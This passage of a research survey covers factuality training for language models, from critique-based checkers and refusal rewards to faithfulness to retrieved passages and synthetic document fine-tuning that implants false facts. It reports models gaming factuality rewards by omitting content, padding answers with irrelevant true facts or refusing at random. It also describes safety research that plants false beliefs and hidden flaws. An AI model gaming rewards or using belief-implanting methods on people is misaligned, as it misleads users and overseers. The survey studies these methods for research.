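FactTune can only choose among answers that the model has already written. If all ten biographies contain the same mistake, the better one in each pair contains it too. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, correct the answers first. Their checker, FENCE, has 8 billion parameters and produces an explanation for each verdict, which the generator uses to revise its answer. On the ten data sets that Tang and colleagues used to test MiniCheck, FENCE scored 74.7, the same as MiniCheck.

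When FENCE finds no support for a claim, a program prompts the generator to judge whether the claim is factual, without showing it any source. If the generator outputs "unknown", it has to delete the claim. Otherwise it corrects the claim using FENCE's explanation. This is meant to keep facts the model has barely learned out of the training data. FENCE then scores the original and revised answers, and the generator trains on the best ones, first by imitation and then with DPO.

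| Llama 3 8B, biographies of 100 people | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.8 | 17.2 | 51.0% |
| FactTune, with Llama 3 as the checker | 18.8 | 13.3 | 58.5% |
| FactTune, with FENCE as the checker | 20.1 | 12.9 | 60.9% |
| Also correcting false claims | 20.0 | 11.1 | 64.4% |
| Correcting some and deleting others | 20.4 | 10.8 | 65.4% |

The better checker and the corrections account for most of the gain over FactTune. Deleting little-known facts adds only one point, which is less than one might expect given the damage that unknown facts do in supervised training. Using DPO and choosing the best answers may already limit this damage.

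The number of correct facts rose along with accuracy, so the model didn't improve its score simply by writing less. It wrote less about obscure people and refused more often to write about them, but wrote more about famous ones. Training and evaluation both used evidence from the same three search tools, so any gaps in what those tools find would affect both.

### Saying less, or saying only safe things

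When the reward is the share of an answer's facts that the knowledge base supports, the model can raise it by leaving out anything doubtful. A biography with two correct facts scores 100%, while one with 19 correct facts and one error scores 95%.

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure how serious this is and propose a remedy. Before training, they sample eight answers to each question from the base model and check every claim against Wikipedia. The claims Wikipedia supports become a checklist of what the model can and should say. They also train a small model to predict from a claim alone whether Wikipedia would support or refute it.

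During training, another model compares each answer with the checklist. If n₁ items agree with the answer, n₂ contradict it and n₃ are missing from it, the two checklist rewards are

recall = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃) and precision = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂).

The third reward, truthfulness, is the small model's average score for all claims in the answer, including those outside the checklist. In the best version, truthfulness had a weight of one half and the other two rewards had a quarter each. Smaller terms covered format, length and general quality.

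The next table shows how each part affects Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. The first two columns come from LongWiki, the part of *HalluLens* that asks for long answers. Its recall score measures how close an answer comes to a target of 32 supported claims. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's on another set of questions.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Preferred |
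|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.66 | 0.44 | |
| Checklist only | 0.68 | 0.42 | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 0.37 | 0.72 | 36.8% |
| Both | 0.68 | 0.55 | 94.6% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone gave by far the highest precision but nearly halved recall. Rewarding both truthfulness and the content an answer ought to contain improved precision without this loss. The objection therefore holds when only truthfulness is rewarded, but a developer can largely answer it by using both rewards.

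The method also worked on models of other sizes. It raised the precision of a 32-billion-parameter model on LongWiki from 0.45 to 0.53 and its recall from 0.66 to 0.81. This is the largest model in the experiments described so far in this section, but the leading commercial models are much larger. They have fewer gaps in their knowledge and may respond differently to the method.

The gains also look large because they are measured against the untrained base model. On biographies, the 14-billion-parameter model's share of supported facts rose from 46.8% to 61.2%, but the ordinary instruction-tuned version of Qwen already had 61.1%. The method raised that version's share to only 65.0%. Recall improved more clearly, rising from 0.41 to 0.69 on one set of long answers.

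A model can also raise its score by adding statements that are easy to support. In an answer about Marie Curie's research, "Paris is the capital of France" is true but useless. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) found that rewarding only the share of supported facts raised precision by 24.7 points, but a judge preferred the new answers to the old ones only 43.5% of the time. Adding a reward for detail improved precision further but lowered the preference rate to 36.9%, because the model padded its answers with general facts.

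Replacing the reward for detail with one for relevance raised the figure to 54.4%, and precision was still 23.1 points higher than before training. But whether a relevance reward works depends on how heavily it is weighted. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reran FactGRPO, a method that rewards both factuality and relevance, and found that the reward still rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims because the factuality term outweighed the relevance term. For every method that wrote long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained such claims.

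The same study scored each method's answers with every other method's reward, adjusted for length. The rewards conflicted with each other and with the benchmarks, and answers earned credit for length, format or brevity. A rising reward during training is therefore poor evidence that the answers are becoming more factual, unless a separate test confirms it.

*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) extends the checklist idea by listing the information that a good answer to each question should cover, using a reference document where there is one, and rewarding the model for covering it. Unlike the checklist made from the base model's own claims, this list can include facts that the model doesn't know, so it could encourage guessing unless errors are penalized heavily enough.

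### True facts that the base lacks

If a model's reasoning contains four facts that Wikipedia supports and a fifth that is true but not in Wikipedia, KnowRL's fact term is 0.8. Without the fifth fact, it would be 1.0. The term therefore penalises a true fact that Wikipedia lacks as much as a false claim.

The three labels that Li and Ng use reduce this problem but don't remove it. A fact missing from the evidence counts as 0 and brings the average of the five sentences down to 0.8, while a contradicted one brings it down to 0.6. The model still gets a higher reward by leaving out a true statement that the evidence doesn't cover.

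Li and colleagues go further by training their truthfulness model only on claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes, leaving out those on which it has too little information. A true claim missing from Wikipedia is therefore never labelled false, though it can't enter the checklist either. FENCE searches the web and a knowledge graph as well as Wikipedia, which should leave fewer true claims without support, but it treats any that are still unsupported as errors to correct or delete.

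A general assistant loses little by omitting details that no encyclopedia records, but a model for local history or a specialised trade could lose much of its value. The developer of such a model needs a knowledge base for that field before using any of these rewards.

### Fewer errors without new knowledge

None of these methods is designed to teach the model new facts. Li and colleagues deliberately avoid doing so by limiting their checklist to what the base model could already generate. KnowRL left the number of right answers on SimpleQA unchanged at five. A critic could say that the model has only learned to decline to answer.

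Replacing a false answer with a refusal still helps anyone who would have believed the answer. But the model has to refuse the questions it would otherwise get wrong. If it refuses at random, it loses right answers at the same rate as wrong ones.

SimpleQA results hardly show whether the model learned where its knowledge ends or just refused more questions at random, because the untrained model was right on only 5 of the 239 questions that it answered. It would have lost only one or two right answers by refusing 61 of those questions at random. When Ren and colleagues sampled five answers to each Chinese question, the share of answers that were right fell from 10.2% to 8.4% after KnowRL. The model answered less than half as many questions as before, but its answers were no more accurate than if it had refused at random, which counts against the claim that it had learned where its knowledge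 ends.

Other methods have produced more selective refusals. Qwen3-8B rarely refused to answer before it was trained with the binary reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Afterward, it declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a collection of short factual questions, and 27.5% of those in GPQA. If it had refused this often at random, it would have lost about half of its right answers on PopQA, but accuracy fell by less than 15% of its earlier value.

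In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) got a similar result without rewarding refusals. They trained the model on examples in which it answers a question, asks itself a second question that tests the answer, and declines to answer if the two replies are inconsistent. Across several model families and sizes, this reduced hallucination rates by 9.7–53.3% and recall by 0.4–5.7%.

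A developer can run the same comparison on her own model by taking the questions it refuses only after training and calculating what share of them it answered correctly before. If that share is as high as the model's earlier accuracy on all the questions it answered, training has made it refuse more often without making it any better at distinguishing questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

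## Training a model to follow or reject invented sources

Suppose a prompt contains the altered passage that places Super Mario in Italy, and the user asks which country he comes from. CANOE, the training method from Si and colleagues, rewards the answer "Italy" because it treats ignoring the passage as the mistake. *Finetune-RAG* (Lee, Lin and Tan, 2025) treats believing the false passage as the mistake, so it would put a genuine article next to it and train the model to answer "Japan". Both methods aim to reduce hallucination when a model answers from retrieved documents.

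The labels don't strictly contradict each other, because the prompts differ. In CANOE the false passage is the only text on the subject, while in Finetune-RAG a true passage always accompanies it. One model could learn both to follow a lone source and to choose between two that disagree. The hard case is a lone source that is wrong, because CANOE trains the model to repeat the error and Finetune-RAG includes no examples of this kind.

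### Preferring the passage to memory

*Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a forerunner of CANOE, collects Wikidata triples about popular subjects, has GPT-4 describe each subject, and replaces one or more facts in the description. In one passage, the English footballer Bobby Moore is an American citizen and the president of the United States is Željko Komšić. The task is to name the head of state of Moore's country. A "faithful" response reasons from the passage to Komšić, and a "stubborn" one reasons from the real facts to Charles III. *Context-DPO* then uses DPO on these pairs to train the model to prefer the faithful response.

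The resulting dataset, ConFiQA, has 18,000 questions in three equal parts: questions that need a single fact, questions that need several facts of which one is false, and questions that need several false facts. On the single-fact questions, Context-DPO raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 35.8% to 69.7% for Llama 3 8B and from 24.0% to 74.3% for Qwen2-7B. Supervised fine-tuning on the faithful responses alone hardly changed these shares (36.9% and 24.8%). The larger gains apparently required training data that also included the remembered answer, marked as worse.

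### Four kinds of passage and three rewards

Si and colleagues reused the 41 Wikidata relations selected by Bi and colleagues, as well as their method for finding popular subjects. Si and colleagues' 10,000 training examples fall into four groups.

| Kind of context | Examples | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 2,000 | Find an answer that the passage states |
| Reasoning-required | 2,000 | Combine two to four linked facts |
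| Inconsistent | 1,000 | Find the relevant text among up to three |
| Counterfactual | 5,000 | Give the passage's answer although it is false |

The name "inconsistent" is misleading because these prompts join passages that belong to different questions and contradict each other only by chance. The model therefore gets little practice choosing between conflicting accounts. The counterfactual examples are false versions of the other three kinds.

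For each question, the model writes its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, and finally a short answer of a few words. It can earn points for an exact short answer (the accuracy reward), for the format, and for the long answer (the proxy reward). To score the long answer, a program replaces the passage with it and asks the model the question again. The long answer earns a point if the model then gives the expected short answer.

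The proxy reward lets Si and colleagues score long answers without a checker, but it can miss unsupported claims. If the long answer is "Super Mario comes from Italy, where a studio in Milan designed him", the model can extract "Italy" and earn the reward, even if the passage never mentions a studio.

Si and colleagues added this reward because plain GRPO on the short questions had taught the model to copy a few words from the source whatever the task was. When asked to summarise an article about the business of comedy clubs, it wrote "Comedy clubs". GPT-4o rated the model's long answers 23.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 64.3 before training and 79.7 with CANOE. A copied phrase nearly always has support in the source, so the faithfulness score would have been excellent, and they left it out for this version.

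### What the false passages contributed

CANOE raised the average exact-match score of Llama 3 8B from 47.7% to 70.3% across eleven data sets. The average uses accuracy instead of exact match for multiple-choice questions, and for summaries and other long answers it uses the share in which MiniCheck finds no unsupported statement.

Much of the gain also comes from shorter answers. On FiQA, which asks the ConFiQA questions with true passages, exact matches rose from 11.4% to 82.7%, which accounts for about nine points of the 22.6-point gain. The untrained model had included the right answer 59.3% of the time, but usually in a sentence that fails an exact match. If any answer that contains the right one counts as correct, the overall average rises from 57.4% to 73.6%. The table uses this more lenient measure, except for FaithEval, where the model picks an option.

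| Training of Llama 3 8B | ConFiQA (false passages) | FiQA (true passages) | FaithEval (false passages) | FollowRAG (search results) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 59.3 | 52.0 | 44.8 |
| Supervised, on CANOE's data | 70.3 | 59.9 | 43.0 | 21.0 |
| Context-DPO | 72.9 | 59.5 | 37.5 | 43.8 |
| CANOE | 80.9 | 84.9 | 74.6 | 51.7 |

The part of the 2025 benchmark FaithEval shown in the table has 1,000 multiple-choice science questions, each with a passage that supports a wrong answer. The score is the share of questions on which a model chooses the passage's answer. Context-DPO lowered it from 52.0% to 37.5% for one model and from 56.1% to 45.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. Training the models to accept false claims about citizenships and presidents had made them less likely to accept false claims about science. The multiple-choice format may explain part of the drop, because Context-DPO had trained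 on chains of full sentences. Si and colleagues also trained the rival Context-DPO models themselves, so their results are weaker evidence than a neutral comparison would be.

CANOE had an advantage on ConFiQA and FiQA because its training passages cover the same relations and similar subjects. Its gains on FaithEval and on a set of altered passages from Natural Questions, where its score rose from 45.2% to 73.4%, are therefore better evidence that its training generalizes.

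Si and colleagues tested how much the false passages mattered by replacing all 5,000 of them with true ones. The average score on the short-answer tests fell from 73.1% to 67.8%. It had been 51.9% before any training, so three quarters of the improvement remained without any false passages. Replacing the 1,000 inconsistent contexts with straightforward ones lowered the average by almost three points, a larger drop per example. The losses may be larger on the tests with false passages, but the paper doesn't break these results down by test.

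The long answers improved less. As measured by MiniCheck, the share of fully supported summaries of BBC articles rose from 64.2% to 74.4%, and the share of fully supported long answers to questions rose from 58.5% to 64.9%. MiniCheck makes many mistakes on individual claims, so some of the increase could come from a writing style that it is more likely to label as supported.

### A true document beside a false one

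Lee and colleagues built 1,653 examples from legal documents, scientific papers, news articles and technical reports. Each example pairs an extract from a real document with a plausible but fictitious counterpart written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o also wrote the answer to the question, using only the real extract. The prompt tells the model to use the information provided and add no knowledge of its own.

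They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 80% of the examples for about one pass and kept 10% for testing. GPT-4o judged the answers, seeing only the real extract. The share it marked as accurate rose from 76.97% (127 of 165 test questions) to 98.18% (162 of 165). Enclosing the extracts in XML tags to separate them more clearly didn't help, with 96.97% marked as accurate.

An answer counts as "accurate" if every detail in it appears in the real extract, so this is a consistency label with the real extract as the source. An answer fails if it adds a detail from the fictitious text, or even a true detail from the model's memory. An incomplete answer can pass, so a model could raise its score by writing less. This probably didn't happen, because GPT-4o's ratings for helpfulness and depth also rose.

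It is less clear how the trained model recognises the false text. When two extracts give different revenues for an obscure company, the model can't rely on memory and needs some clue in the prompt. Lee and colleagues expect it to use the clues a careful reader would, such as a date that is too old or a company with a similar name. But GPT-4o wrote every false text and none of the real ones, so the model could have learned to reject text in GPT-4o's style. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their fictitious texts may differ from real retrieval errors, but they don't test whether a model can identify them by style alone.

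The order of the texts could also reveal which one is real. The paper doesn't state which text came first or whether the order varied, and if the real one always came first, the model could learn to answer from the first text. The file names that the prompt gives for each extract may be another clue. The untrained model already passed 77% of the time, which suggests that many of the false texts were easy to reject or didn't answer the question as directly.

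A developer could find out by swapping the two texts and training a small classifier to pick the real one without seeing the question. If the classifier succeeds, GPT-4o can paraphrase the real extracts too, so that both texts share its style. Until someone does this, the 98% is weak evidence that the model would reject an outdated report or a mistake that a person wrote.

### The argument for training on false passages

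Few developers want a model that believes Super Mario is Italian. The argument for rewarding that answer has four premises:

1. Models override their sources from memory.
2. Only a conflict between the source and memory reveals which of them a model has used.
3. The habit of following false passages carries over to real documents.
4. Real documents are mostly right.

If all four are true, the falsehoods are a teaching device, and users benefit later when the model reads true documents more faithfully.

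The evidence that models override their sources is mixed. Bi and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave the passage's answer to 12.1% of the single-fact questions in ConFiQA and the real-world answer to 56.7%. When Si and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 500 questions of this kind, 52.2% of its answers contained the passage's answer. The scoring may explain much of the gap, because Bi and colleagues don't give credit for an answer that also mentions the real fact, such as "The passage gives Italy, but Super Mario comes from Japan," although many users would prefer such an answer.

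Other tests found the opposite problem, that models follow false sources too readily. For *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected Reddit posts with factual mistakes and wrote multiple-choice questions about them. GPT-4o answered 84.1% of the questions correctly without the posts and 12.5% with them. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single conflicting source about 94–100% of the time, even when it contradicted facts they were certain of.

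Differences in the type of passage probably explain some of this disagreement. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models accepted coherent counter-evidence but resisted mixed evidence, especially about popular facts. ConFiQA combines popular subjects with descriptions that are false in one place and true in others, so models are likely to resist it. When a fluent document covers an ordinary subject, models seem to err more often by accepting too much.

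Bi and colleagues also concluded that larger and newer models follow their sources less, but the results of Si and colleagues show no steady trend with size. Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters scored 61.0%, 47.3%, 66.4% and 52.3% on ConFiQA. These models date from 2024, and current ones may behave differently.

Rewards can teach a model to favour a passage over its memory only when the two conflict. If both lead to "Japan", an answer from either source earns the same reward. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on many answers that the model already knew even increased its reliance on memory, and gives this as the reason for training on ConFiQA.

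A true source can also conflict with what a model has learned. If a model learned that Roku has its headquarters in Los Gatos, a developer can train it on a true article that places them in San Jose. The label then matches both the source and the world. Such articles are harder to collect in bulk than altered triples, because the developer needs facts that changed after the model's training data ended. A source written about an invented game like *Marsh Lantern* also makes the model rely on the text, but it gives no practice at setting a memory aside.

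CANOE's results on FollowRAG support the claim that the habit of following supplied passages carries over to real documents. FollowRAG pairs ordinary questions with retrieved passages, some of which are irrelevant or lack the answer, and CANOE raised Llama's score from 44.8% to 51.7%. Context-DPO and supervised fine-tuning also made the model follow false passages more often, but both lowered its FollowRAG score, and supervised fine-tuning cut it by more than half. Learning to follow false passages is therefore not enough to improve the score, and CANOE's gain may come more from its reinforcement learning or the practice in reasoning.

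*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites two experiments that give another reason for caution. In the first, confident wording made models follow a passage more often in controlled tests. In the later one, confident wording had almost no relation to how models used real documents.

None of these papers measures how often real documents are right, and this rate differs between a hospital's own guidelines and the open web. Even a high rate may not be enough, because following a document matters only when it disagrees with the model. Suppose that 95% of documents are right, that the model's memory is right on 70% of questions, and that the two kinds of error are independent. In 1,000 questions, following the document corrects the model 285 times and introduces an error 35 times. The document is right in 89% of these 320 cases.

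If the model's memory is right on 98% of questions, the same documents correct it 19 times and mislead it 49 times, so the document is right in only 28% of the cases where exactly one of them is right. This calculation leaves out the main purpose of retrieval, which is to supply facts that the model never learned or that have since changed, and the errors are unlikely to be fully independent. Still, when a model knows a subject well, it isn't enough for the documents to be mostly right. They have to be more reliable than the model on the questions that users actually ask.

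### A leaflet with the wrong dose

A leaflet for paracetamol might misprint the maximum daily dose for adults as 40 grams instead of 4. If a proofreader puts the leaflet into a prompt and asks which maximum it lists, the model should answer 40 grams, because silently correcting the figure would hide the error she is looking for. But a patient who asks how much he can safely take in a day, using the same leaflet, should be told that the usual limit is 4 grams and that the leaflet is wrong, since taking 40 grams could kill him.

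CANOE trains a model to answer questions about the world from the passage in its prompt, even when the passage is false. For example, when the question is "What is the country of origin of Super Mario?" and the passage has been altered to say Italy, only "Italy" earns the accuracy reward. A developer can add an instruction to answer from the passage, which makes it clearer that the question is about the text. She would then want the model to follow invented passages only when that instruction is present.

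Si and colleagues' tests don't establish this. The trained models kept their accuracy on a closed-book test of factuality, but that test used FaithEval's science questions without any passage, so it doesn't show what the models would tell the patient, who has a false source in front of him and wants the truth. In the tests that do include a false passage, the false answer counts as correct.

The scoring also discourages the best reply to the patient. If the model answers that the leaflet gives 40 grams but that this is ten times the usual limit, MiniCheck should reject the whole reply, because the leaflet doesn't support the claim about the usual limit and one unsupported statement is enough to fail a long answer. The proxy reward has a similar flaw, since a model that reads its own warning in place of the leaflet may answer "4 grams" and lose the point.

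Finetune-RAG would help the patient if the search also returned a correct leaflet. If it returned only the faulty one, the instruction to add no outside knowledge would make the model more likely to answer 40 grams. If both leaflets were in the prompt and the proofreader asked about the faulty one, the model might wrongly give her the figure from the correct one, because it had been trained to ignore texts that look false.

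### Trust and distrust in one model

Some methods train both behaviours together. Huang and colleagues call the goal situated faithfulness, meaning answering correctly whether the source is right or wrong. They test each question once with a correct source and once with an incorrect one, then average the two accuracies. A model that can answer a share m of the questions from memory can score at most (1 + m) / 2, because it can't answer the rest when the source is wrong.

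In their training method, CR-DPO, Huang and colleagues first have the model answer a question from memory. If the answer is wrong, they give the model a correct source and have it explain why the source is right. That explanation becomes the better response in a preference pair. For the worse response, they tell the model that its own answer is right and have it argue against the source. If the answer from memory is right, they give the model a false source, and the argument against the source becomes the better response.

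Llama 3 8B scored 51.0% across six data sets when simply given the source with the question. Prompting it to weigh the source against its memory gave 53.5%, and CR-DPO raised this to 62.4%. The maximum for this model is about 74%. A rule that uses the answer from memory whenever the model is confident enough reached 58.7% without any training.

The average doesn't show a serious loss of accuracy on FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time. With correct sources, accuracy fell from 91.3% when the model simply received the source to 70.0% after CR-DPO. With false sources, it rose from 2.7% to 29.3%. A developer who uses retrieval mainly to keep a model up to date might reasonably reject this tradeoff.

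Stronger models may not need the training. Huang and colleagues raised GPT-4o's score from 53.9% to about 78% by changing the prompt, mainly by warning it that the source might be wrong. If a sentence in the prompt can change whether a model trusts a source, developers should check that the model still responds to such instructions after training on false passages.

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) reverses the labels of Context-DPO. Its method, Knowledgeable-R1, uses the false passages from ConFiQA but counts the real-world answer as correct, so the model is now rewarded for answering "Charles III" to the question about Bobby Moore. Half of the training passages are true and half are false. The model writes some answers with the passage in the prompt and some from memory, without it. A program then treats the answers from memory as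 if the model had written them with the passage, and compares all the answers in one group.

Suppose the passage places Super Mario in Italy. The model writes "Italy" twice with the passage and "Japan" twice without it. The rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1, with a mean and a standard deviation of 0.5, so each "Japan" gets an advantage of +1 and each "Italy" −1. Training therefore makes "Japan" more probable even when the false passage is in the prompt. Plain GRPO would have provided no training signal here, because both answers the model wrote with the passage were wrong and got the same reward.

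If the passage is true and the answer from memory is wrong, the method rewards the answer from the passage and penalizes the answer from memory. It multiplies the penalty by a factor β between 0.01 and 1, so that the model doesn't stop using its memory, but leaves the reward at full strength. In training on ConFiQA, β settled at 0.01 within eight steps, which reduces a penalty of −1 to −0.01.

The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on the ConFiQA questions that need several facts, one of which is false in the altered version.

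| Method | True passage | False passage |
|---|---|---|
| No training, question only | 27.7 | 25.9 |
| No training, with passage | 65.7 | 13.5 |
| Plain GRPO | 77.6 | 26.9 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 75.1 | 43.9 |

Knowledgeable-R1 scores 2.5 points lower than plain GRPO when the passage is true and 17 points higher when it is false. Based on these figures, it is the better choice unless more than about 87% of the passages are true. On single-fact questions, it did slightly better than plain GRPO with both true and false passages.

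The 43.9% is suspiciously high. The untrained model could answer only 25.9% of these questions from memory, so the trained model must have done more than recall what it already knew. On another part of ConFiQA, it answered 22.6% correctly when neither its memory before training nor the passage had the right answer. It may have learned facts about ConFiQA's small set of popular subjects during training, or found clues in the passage's unaltered sentences. Either would make it look better at judging sources than it is.

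A system could also check whether the retrieved text conflicts with its memory before it answers. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) distinguishes compliance, in which the retrieved text overrides a different answer from memory, from resolution, in which the system detects the difference and decides between the two. The paper's procedure prompts the model for its answer from memory while the retrieved text is still in the prompt, so the text may influence that answer too. Huang and colleagues avoid this by prompting without the text, which requires another call to the model.

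All these methods reward the true answer, so they would serve the patient better than the proofreader. To serve both, a developer could pair every false passage with two questions. "Which country does the article give for Super Mario?" would be labeled "Italy", and "Which country does Super Mario come from?" would be labeled "Japan". Because both questions come with the same passage, the model can earn both rewards only by attending to the question.

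This works only for facts the model knows. If it has never learned the safe dose of a drug, rewarding the correct figure would train it to guess. For such questions, the better label is an answer that gives the leaflet's dose, names the leaflet as the source and says that the model can't confirm the figure.

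## When invented documents become the training text

An altered passage in the prompt mostly gives the model practice at reading. If the developer instead trains the model to produce the passage, as in pretraining, the loss for a document of words w₁ to w_n is

−Σ log π(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1}), summed over t from 1 to n,

where π is the probability that the model gives to each word after the words before it. When the document begins "Super Mario originated in", nothing earlier in the text contains the answer, so training has to change the weights to make "Italy" likely. The formula also has no place for a label. The developer may have a file that lists the passage as invented, but the model trains only on the words.

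### Implanting a fact on purpose

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) uses this effect deliberately. A researcher picks a false statement, has a language model write thousands of documents that treat it as true, and trains another model on them. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, describe several uses in safety research: giving a model false information about its situation to see how it behaves, building models with hidden flaws to test whether auditors can find them, and replacing dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods.

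Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Their procedure has four steps:

1. They write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false fact is true, including background and consequences.
2. A language model proposes types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, and ideas for each type. It then writes the documents and revises them once.
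3. A program puts a short marker in front of each document and mixes 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
4. The model trains on the mixture, except for the marker itself.

The documents are about 500 tokens long, and a full set costs around $80.

The marker and the web pages are meant to stop the model from bringing up the false fact unprompted. One such fact was that the drug Relyvrio had done well in trials and won unanimous approval. When asked how the US regulator evaluates drugs for rare neurological diseases, a model trained on this fact offered Relyvrio as an example. The marker and web pages made such mentions much rarer, though still somewhat more common than before training. They had little effect on the model's false answers to direct questions about the fact.

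### How firmly the model holds the fact

Slocum and colleagues call an implanted fact a "belief" when it works like something the model learned in pretraining. One of their implanted facts was the false claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F; the usual temperature is 350°F. To test whether the claim generalised, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. None of these tasks mentions the claim, but the answers should change if the model uses it.

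The researchers tested whether the model would keep to the false claim when challenged. They told it that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. A language model judged whether each answer fitted the false or the true version better. The results exclude ambiguous answers.

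On these tests, SDF did better than two alternatives. A persuasive prompt also made the model use the false fact in its work, but the model often gave it up when challenged. A method that edits facts directly in the weights mostly failed even without a challenge. The variety of the documents seems to explain part of SDF's success. Training on paraphrases of a single description worked about as well on direct questions, but much worse on tasks like the oven code.

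For the internal test, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on the model's hidden states to separate ordinary true statements from false ones, then applied it to the implanted facts. The probe usually classified the implanted version as true and the correct version as false, except for the most implausible facts. This is weak evidence of a deep change, because the probe gave similar results for models that saw the false fact only in the prompt, and those models often dropped the fact under pressure.

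Slocum and colleagues used a stricter probe, which was more likely to find a difference. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, then trained probes on these and 20 other facts to tell true statements from false ones. They tested each probe on a fact that was not in its training data.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Result with the stricter probe |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Undetected in every case |
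| Event before they end | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Undetected in three of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Detected |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Detected |

Detection doesn't prove that the model rejects a fact, because a probe could be detecting quirks of the invented documents instead. For example, they used words expressing surprise far more often than web pages do.

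The challenges gave a similar ranking. Most of the plausible falsehoods survived, while the obvious ones were easily dislodged. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The results for recent events somewhat overstate the effect of training, because the real events were surprising and the model often favoured the false version even before this training.

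More reasoning didn't help the model correct itself. The reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model sometimes included the common advice of 350°F, but the model still answered 450°F. Models in these experiments switched answers during their reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

Models learn plausible falsehoods most easily, which is a problem for anyone who makes altered sources. Replacing a name with another of the same type makes a passage more realistic, but it also makes the false fact easier to learn if the passage ends up in the training text. A single stray passage is unlikely to implant a false fact. Models usually learned the implanted facts after training on somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. For plausible facts, though, many passes over a much smaller set also worked, so a small number of documents isn't necessarily safe.

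### Whether the named source matters

Slocum and colleagues found that training on their documents instilled false facts equally well whether the documents named real, respected people and institutions, believable fictional ones, or none. They had a language model revise the documents into these versions to test whether a source's reputation matters in training as it does to a careful reader. Such a reader gives more weight to a claim from a well-known university than to one from an unfamiliar institute.

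In an earlier paper, *Implicit Meta-Learning May Lead Language Models to Trust More Reliable Sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) found signs that models can learn during training to give more weight to documents that look reliable.

The two findings are compatible. A model presumably cannot learn which sources to trust without examples in which one kind of source is right more often than another. Each set of documents from Slocum and colleagues repeated the same false claim and treated its institutions alike, so it contained no such examples. Any preference among sources would have had to come from pretraining, and 40,000 documents that all agreed may have outweighed it.

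On some tests, the model learned the false facts less strongly when everyday language replaced technical language in the documents. But this change also made the documents more generic, so the loss of apparent authority may not explain the result. Realism mattered less than how consistently the documents agreed with the description of the invented world and how directly they stated its claims. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will learn less from a document because its source is invented.

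### Writing the label into the text

An obvious way to restore the missing label is to state in the document that it is false. Slocum and colleagues tried increasingly blunt notices, including one that called the text "a fake document from Makebelievistan". The most detailed notice summarised the invented world and identified which parts were false.

| Addition to the training text | Plausible falsehoods | Obvious falsehoods |
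|---|---|---|
| Short notice that the document is false | Took hold | Weaker |
| Notice that lists the false parts | Took hold | Weaker |
| Instruction to pretend, before a document | Weaker on one of the tests | Did not take hold |
| Instruction to pretend, in a chat | Did not take hold | Did not take hold |

The notices made little or no difference for plausible falsehoods. When asked whether such a document was trustworthy, the model identified the notice and classified the text as false, but this did not affect what it learned from the text. Training a model beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about SDF made no difference either.

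The exception used chats instead of documents. Each chat began with the false facts, a statement that they were false, and an instruction to pretend they were true. When Slocum and colleagues tested the trained model without this opening text, it gave the true answers. They suggest that training had changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

A simpler explanation for part of this is that the instruction contained the false facts, so the model could produce the right words by copying them and had less need to store the facts in its weights. Copying can't explain all of it, because the most detailed notice also summarised the false facts and the model still learned them. The chat format also seems to matter, since the same kind of instruction worked only partly when placed before a document.

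The safest way to use invented text is therefore to keep it in the prompt and train only on the answer. If the model must learn to write the text itself, a warning at the top is not enough.

### Telling real things from invented ones

SDF can also damage knowledge that has nothing to do with the implanted fact. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) devised a test for this in *Grafting*, a study of moving beliefs from one version of a model to another. The test asks whether a named thing is real or fictional and measures how likely the model is to continue with each word. For an entity e, the probability that the model treats it as real is

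p(e) = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional")).

Sutradhar and Roger ran the test on a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. They paired 24 invented names with real things of the same type, such as the Ondari River with the Irrawaddy River and the mineral orrenite with olivine. A second set paired famous fiction, such as Hogwarts, with real counterparts. The separation score is the average p(e) for the real things minus the average for the fictional ones, so 1 means perfect separation and 0 means the model doesn't separate the two groups.

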